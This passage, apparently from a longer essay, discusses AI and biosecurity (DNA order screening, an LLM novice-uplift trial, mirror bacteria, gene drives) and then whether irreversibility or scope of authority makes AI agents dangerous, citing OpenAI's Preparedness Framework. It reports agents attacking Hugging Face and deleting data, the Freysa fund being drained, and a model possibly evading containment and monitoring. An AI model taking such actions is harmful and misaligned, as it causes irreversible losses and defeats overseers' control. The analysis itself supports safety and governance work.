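How much the AI contributed is less clear. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, praised the laboratory work but objected that the preprint had no explicit baselines. The AI would have added little if a biologist making ordinary changes to the same virus had also produced 16 working versions out of 285.

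A design that does something nobody predicted is a more serious problem than one that fails to work, which wastes some laboratory time. In March 2006, six healthy men in a London drug trial received an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had not harmed monkeys. Within a day all six were critically ill with organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The developers had gone well beyond a computer check by testing the antibody in living animals, and the results still wrongly suggested that the dose would be safe for people.

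For this reason, AI design works best when people combine it with experiments. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein. Hindustan Times reports that the cost fell from $698 to $422 a gram over six rounds, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

Fast testing helps with questions that can be answered safely in a laboratory. The company with the oil-eating bacteria can measure how quickly they digest oil in a tank, but the tank doesn't contain everything that lives on the beach. Even if it did, by the rule of three, a few dozen uneventful tests could not rule out a rare failure. The company could learn for certain how the bacteria behave after release only by releasing them.

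Reviewers increasingly have to make this kind of prediction. On 28 July 2026 the White House restricted two categories of high-risk biological research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier oversight was based on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the potential consequences of the research. The new policy can therefore cover an unlisted organism, but someone has to judge what it might do.

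### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and then fill, delay or reject the order. The customer check matters because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls DNA suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". The federal screening standard was due to change on 13 October. It covered sequences that resemble something on a government list, and would instead cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. When Ram wrote on 2 October, the guidance for applying the new standard had not been published. A computer can compare two sequences quickly, but judging what an unfamiliar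 sequence does involves the same uncertainty as designing one.

An October 2025 study in *Science* found that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer-based tests. Screening companies issued fixes before the study was published.

In the United States, nucleic acid screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. The government later made it a condition of research funding, and an executive order in May 2025 withdrew that framework for revision or replacement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes these changes. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

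NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

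Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, address this gap, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening.

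*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), 王方's Chinese summary of a *Science* news story, reports that biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

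American rules don't bind foreign suppliers. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt screening anyway if they needed it to sell to American customers, and notes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

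The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). It also wants policies to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Without that uncertainty, 80% coverage would protect much less than it seems to, because the buyer could go straight to those suppliers.

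### Can an AI help a beginner build it?

Once the DNA arrives, somebody has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do it. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, and neither group received training in anything except safety and using AI.

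The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, it would have needed about 430 people in each group. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from cutting the chance by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

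The group with AI did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI thought the AI was less useful at the end than they had in the second week.

Biologists often explain such results by tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from a text. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause, which was that the models often gave wrong advice, so some people failed before their manual skill could matter. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

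The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into capable virologists in eight weeks. It is weak evidence about late-2026 models, and it was not meant to measure how much AI helps an expert.

Anthropic has judged its own newer models more cautiously. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) treats them as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outsiders can't fully check this judgement, but the two thresholds reflect a real difference in difficulty, because the maker of a novel weapon would have to find out whether it works, which others have already done for known weapons.

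### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins, and some biologists used to see a complete mirror cell as an attractive long-term goal.

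In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, called for people to abandon that goal. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that escaped could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. The scientists thought building one would take at least ten years.

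Scientists disagree about how far research should go before it stops. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting that work for fear of a mirror-image organism that remains far off. Mirror-image drugs could be valuable because the body breaks them down slowly. A single mirror protein also can't reproduce. Others worry that each larger component, such as a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, would bring a whole mirror cell closer.

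A mirror bacterium also might not find enough to eat, since most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that certain ordinary bacteria can live on those alone. The obvious way to settle the question would be to make a mirror bacterium and see whether it grows, but they oppose making one.

### Vaccines and genes that spread themselves

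Some researchers want to release organisms because they spread. In 1999 a Spanish team tested a vaccine against myxomatosis that could pass from one rabbit to another, on a small island off Menorca. Supporters hope such vaccines will protect wild animals that nobody could catch and inject one by one, and so stop diseases before they reach people. *Eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses* (Lentzos, Rybicki and colleagues, 2022) objected that viruses cross borders without permission and evolve after release. A vaccine circulating after five years may therefore differ from the one released.

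A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a species. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive gets itself into nearly all of them. If the drive works perfectly, does its carriers no harm and starts in a share q of the population's gene copies, the share without it after n generations is

(1 − q)^(2ⁿ).

If an idealized gene drive starts at a frequency of 1% in a population, it reaches about 28% after five generations and 92% after eight. An ordinary gene that neither helped nor harmed its carriers would stay near 1%. Real drives work less well, and a population can evolve resistance that stops them.

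The main proposed use of gene drives is against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of one such species within 7 to 11 generations. The same year, Noble, Adlam and colleagues calculated that many existing designs would probably spread well beyond the place of release, even from a small number of animals.

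Esvelt, who helped propose this type of gene drive in 2014, came to oppose using the self-spreading version for most conservation work. If New Zealand released it to remove its invasive possums and a few carriers reached Australia, where possums are native and protected, the drive could spread there too. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) thought self-spreading drives might suit a problem like malaria, where people want to reach the mosquitoes everywhere. For local problems, they preferred versions that die out after some generations.

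Researchers have suggested releasing a second gene drive to overwrite a faulty one. This might stop the harm, but the second drive would stay in the population, and it wouldn't bring back anything that had died out in the meantime. Sunstein's warning that waiting can also do irreversible harm applies here, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

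## Whether irreversibility or scope of authority makes a system dangerous

An AI that designs a gene drive for mosquitoes needs almost no authority. It can hand over one file and stop, and people then decide whether to make and release the modified insects. If they do, the change may spread through the species, and nobody may be able to remove it. An AI that runs a mosquito laboratory for a year has far more authority, but the staff can end the experiment in an afternoon as long as every insect stays in its cage.

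The comparison suggests that danger comes from irreversible effects, and that a system's scope of authority matters little if people can undo whatever it does. A rival view locates the danger in scope of authority, because a system with many permissions and plenty of time can do harm in ways its owners never considered. Others think both matter, along with how severe a harm is and how likely the system is to make a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi hold this combined view and don't want their reversibility classes to replace limits on permissions or judgements of severity.

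### Four systems compared

| | People can undo the effects | Nobody can undo the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | A spelling checker that suggests corrections to a draft | A program that can only approve or refuse payments from a cryptocurrency fund |
| Broad authority | An agent that runs a sealed copy of a company's systems for a month | An agent that runs the company's real payments, email and customer records for a month |

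When two systems have similar authority, irreversibility makes a large difference to how dangerous they are. The spelling checker and the payment program both have little authority. A writer can ignore a bad spelling suggestion, but one wrong approval by the payment program can empty the fund, as Freysa's did. The same is true of the two agents with broad authority, even if they make identical decisions. If the agent in the sealed copy deletes every customer record, the company loads the copy again, but in the real system the deletion may be permanent.

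The scope of a system's authority still affects how dangerous it is when nobody can undo its effects. Freysa could lose only what was in its fund. The agent that runs the real company could, in one night, spend the company's money, email customers' details to strangers and delete the company's records.

The sealed copy is also less safe than it looks, because the company presumably wants to use something the agent makes there. Once an employee takes a price list or a program out of the copy, it can affect real customers, and reloading the copy won't undo the effects.

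### One task with a worldwide effect

The most extreme example of a bounded task with lasting effects is the pivotal act, an idea from Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This deliberately strict definition excludes curing cancer, because people would still face the danger of hostile superintelligent machines.

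One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would do about 27 years of thinking every day, and together they might work out how to make AI safe before anyone built a dangerous one. A wiki page also called *Pivotal act* quotes a better-known example from a discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI builds tiny machines that copy themselves in the open air and uses them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. Yudkowsky offered this to illustrate the power required, not as a plan.

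Limiting an AI's task doesn't limit the task's effect. Melting every chip is a bounded task, since the AI can stop once the last one has melted. Arbital's article on task-directed AGI expects a machine that follows limited orders to be powerful enough for pivotal acts.

The example is weaker evidence about authority. An AI that is allowed to destroy equipment in every country has very broad authority, even if its instruction is short. Its authority would be narrow only if it handed over a design for the tiny machines and people built and released them. The gene drive is a more modest example of the same thing and doesn't depend on a machine that nobody knows how to build.

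Many people doubt that any single act could settle so much. Two of their objections are that sudden changes don't resolve complicated situations and that history contains no earlier pivotal act. *Pivotal acts means something specific* replies that these are very general rules, and that someone who relies on them would get no warning if advanced AI turned out to be an exception. This is a fair answer to a flat dismissal, but it gives no reason to think that a pivotal act is possible.

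A pivotal act is also supposed to be irreversible, because its purpose is to end a danger permanently. Its supporters therefore can't treat irreversibility as bad in itself. They fear a mistake in an act that nobody can undo.

At the other extreme, Arbital describes an AI that only writes proofs of mathematical theorems people have chosen beforehand. A program checks each proof and then throws it away, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. They can't unlearn this, but the knowledge is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Arbital gives no obvious way to save the world with such an AI, though. It argues that anyone can make an AI that is perfectly safe but useless for pivotal acts, such as Google Maps. The hard part is finding a task that would change the world's prospects and that a limited AI could do far more safely than an unlimited one.

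### Trivial acts that nobody can undo

Most irreversible acts do no harm. Boiling an egg can't be undone, and neither can sending a thank-you letter that has been read. Most of the 0.8% of tool calls that Claude rated as irreversible in Anthropic's sample were probably just as ordinary. A reversible mistake can also be serious. If an airline's AI wrongly cancels every flight on a Saturday, hundreds of thousands of people may spend the night in airports before the airline can rebook and compensate them.

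Severity isn't a sufficient guide either. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs, a gate that required approval only for high-severity actions would have paused 9 of the 29 actions linked to successful attacks. But it would have required approval only 1,087 times in the harmless runs, a little over half as often as their own gate.

A simple formula shows how the factors can combine:

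expected lasting loss = N × q × L × u.

N is the number of outputs, q is the chance that an output is harmful and gets past the check, L is the loss from each such output, and u is the share of the loss that nobody can restore or compensate for.

Suppose a program files 100,000 receipts a year and makes an unnoticed mistake on one in 1,000. Each mistake costs $1, and staff eventually recover 90% of the loss. The expected lasting loss is 100,000 × 0.001 × $1 × 0.1, or $10 a year. Another program approves 100 bank wires a year and makes unnoticed mistakes at the same rate. Each mistake costs $50,000, of which the bank recovers a fifth. The expected lasting loss is 100 × 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.8, or $4,000 a year. The second program has equally narrow authority and produces a thousandth as many outputs, but its expected lasting loss is 400 times as large.

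An average like this is a poor guide to losses that a company or a patient could not survive. The formula also holds only if each output causes harm separately.

### Harm from steps that could each be undone

Suppose a regional newspaper has 40 journalists. Each month it gives one routine job, such as the weather or the court listings, to an AI tool and lets one journalist go. If a tool does badly, the editor can hire a beginner and have colleagues train her, which works as long as at least ten experienced journalists are left. A reviewer who asked each month whether the paper could undo the latest change would correctly answer yes for the first 30 months, after which ten journalists remain. A few months later, too few are left to train replacements, and the newsroom can't be rebuilt.

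Each step used up a little of what the paper needed to recover, and checking one step at a time doesn't measure this. POLAR's weakest-step score has a related limitation.

Christiano made a similar point about his low-stakes assumption, under which a small number of decisions never matters much. He imagined a world so full of safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He thought AI could still cause huge trouble there if people didn't understand what it was doing.

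*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to the collapse of civilisation. Most writers expect an AI catastrophe to be decisive, meaning that one abrupt event kills everyone or does damage from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, mass surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs, gradually weaken the institutions that normally help a society recover, until a modest shock brings down several of them together.

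On the accumulative hypothesis, the last event before a collapse might look unremarkable. If years of fake news and fraud had left people distrusting both their government and their banks, the failure of one mid-sized bank might start a panic that officials could no longer calm. An investigator who studied only that failure would miss most of the cause. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use her hypothesis to tell how close a society is to one.

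Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and in the United States about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, but if AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

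Humans could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each company has a reason to hand a few more decisions to AI. People might try to use the law to protect their jobs, but the companies that gained from automation would have more money to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

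Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise, and their opposition could slow, reverse or redirect the process. He also points out that people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly set off a major social conflict before such AI exists.

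Jedlička is right that workers and voters have resisted new technology before, though he uses history to suggest possibilities and doesn't estimate their likelihood. Timing matters most because a strike works only while an employer still needs the strikers. The feedback Jedlička describes can operate if people organise early, but if they wait until AI does most of the work, they may have lost their leverage.

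The harm in these accounts is hard to attribute to irreversibility or authority alone. Thousands of task-limited AIs, each translating one document and then stopping, could leave a country with hardly any human translators, even if no single output were irreversible and no single system had much authority. Checking outputs one by one could miss this harm entirely, because the lasting change would come from the number of systems and how much people had come to depend on them.

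### How authority makes effects harder to undo

Suppose a dental practice has an AI assistant that drafts appointment letters for the receptionist to send. The dentist later lets it send the letters itself, refund payments and delete old records. Its mistakes can now affect patients, bank accounts and files without the receptionist checking its work first.

Wider authority usually means more outputs. If one output in 10,000 does irreversible harm and an assistant produces ten each working day, the chance of at least one such harm in a year of 250 working days is about 22%. At 200 outputs a day and the same rate of harm per output, the chance is over 99%.

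A system with enough authority can also remove the means of recovery. If the dentist asks the assistant to reduce storage costs, it may start keeping backups for one day instead of 90. A record deleted by mistake on a Friday, which the receptionist could previously have restored, would then be permanently lost by Monday. That one decision about backups makes every later deletion more dangerous, even though the delete command hasn't changed. PocketOS narrowly avoided a permanent loss of this kind.

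In the bank wire example, suppose the owner lets the program choose new recipients and switch off the bank's fraud alerts. The program now sends 1,000 wires a year, and the bank recovers none of the money sent in error. The expected lasting loss rises from $4,000 to 1,000 × 0.001 × 50,000 × 1, or $50,000, although the error rate and the size of each wire are the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, describes a larger version of the problem, in which a model skilled at cyberattacks and able to act for long periods without direction might get around the company's containment and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk from the model.

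### Limiting permissions to limit irreversibility

Someone who blames irreversibility can accept all this and still argue that authority matters only because it leads to irreversible effects. Limiting permissions would then be one way to limit irreversibility. *Revisable by Design* supports this view by treating the tools an agent receives as what determines the share of a task's actions that are reversible. If an office assistant can search, read, edit drafts and send email, removing its access to email removes its one irreversible action before it starts work. OpenAI also lists restricted permissions as a safeguard, reasoning that a model can't do severe harm if it has no way to act or can't keep running long enough.

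Limiting an AI system's permissions is often the best protection available, because it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement or on a tired reviewer. But permissions are only a rough guide to what people can undo. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools and found that the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of them. For 20 tools, the developers' labels would have let the tool run without asking, while the draft ratings required approval. The reverse was true for another 41. The draft ratings may themselves be wrong, so the comparison shows only that the two methods often give different results.

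Sometimes the irreversible action is the job the AI was given. If an AI's job is to approve payments, its owner can cap the amount but can't remove its permission to approve them. An AI that writes designs can do harm without any further permission, because the people who use its designs supply the authority to carry them out.

Taking away an agent's permissions can make its mistakes harder to undo. An agent that may edit a file but not copy it can't make a backup first, so giving it the authority to copy the file would make it safer. An owner who wants to limit lasting harm should therefore ask whether each permission lets the agent repair damage as well as cause it.

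For any irreversible actions that remain, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends requiring more evidence and more independent review the harder an action is to repair. An owner might, for example, let an agent edit a press release freely but require two people to approve its publication. The paper also advises describing an undo by its consequences, not only by the command it reversed.

### The five criteria in OpenAI's framework

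Under its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks an area of capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it in the same way with older tools, such as those available in 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

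Because of the "or" in the last criterion, a cyberattack that blacked out a country and did enough damage would meet it even if engineers restored the power within a week. A slow harm would meet it only if nobody could remedy it.

Under these criteria, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The previous version covered self-improvement in a category called model autonomy. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked area, partly because that risk is "potentially irremediable", and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a less urgent list for further research. So OpenAI uses irreversibility mainly to choose which risks to track, and uses limits on authority mainly to control those risks.

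OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria and many of the problems it poses needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would address persuasion through rules for its models, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

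Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, strongly objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI hadn't said which criterion persuasion failed, and the only technical explanation he could find was "instantaneous or irremediable", a phrase he traced to Meta, whose framework OpenAI acknowledges as an influence. He conceded that the criterion has a sensible purpose, because a company can worry less about harm that people can stop after it starts. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to undo in practice, because the people who would have to undo it "would be persuaded not to".

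Suppose a man sends his savings to a fraudster he trusts completely. His bank offers to recall the payment in time, but he refuses because he doesn't believe there was a fraud, so the money is lost even though it could have been recovered. A test of irreversibility may therefore need to cover both people's ability to undo an output and their willingness to do so.

The objection is strongest for an AI that could persuade nearly everyone. If it persuades only some people, others, such as the man's daughter or a court, can still notice and respond. Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well before an AI can persuade nearly everyone, but he gives no evidence about where it begins. Gradual disempowerment also fits the criteria badly. It might well be irremediable in the end, but no test of one model's capabilities would measure it.

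In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) called its separate Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence had shown that its Astra model might reach the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these two developments made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.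 The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Containment and monitoring limit what a model can do unnoticed, so they restrict its authority. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies them in stages, with sealed environments during research and close monitoring when staff start to use a model. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. This would restrict what a machine is able to do as well as what it is allowed to do.

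### Irreversibility in European law and in rules for models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines several kinds of serious incident, but only disruption of critical infrastructure has to be irreversible as well as serious. The other kinds are a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI's mistake caused a regional power cut and engineers repaired everything by evening, the disruption might not count by itself, but a death in a hospital that lost power would.

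The EU's 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models lists difficulty of reversal, speed, and the tendency of one failure to cause others among the features that can make a risk more serious. Companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to assess harmful manipulation, which is close to the category that OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to consider how reversible a harm would be when deciding whether to help with a request. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing to ask a person is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, deals more directly with authority. Under it, a model working on its own should stay within a scope agreed with the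 user and keep side effects under control.

An agent that followed both sets of rules could tidy a folder without asking, but would ask before emptying the bin. Rules like these guide a model but do not prevent it from breaking them, as PocketOS found.
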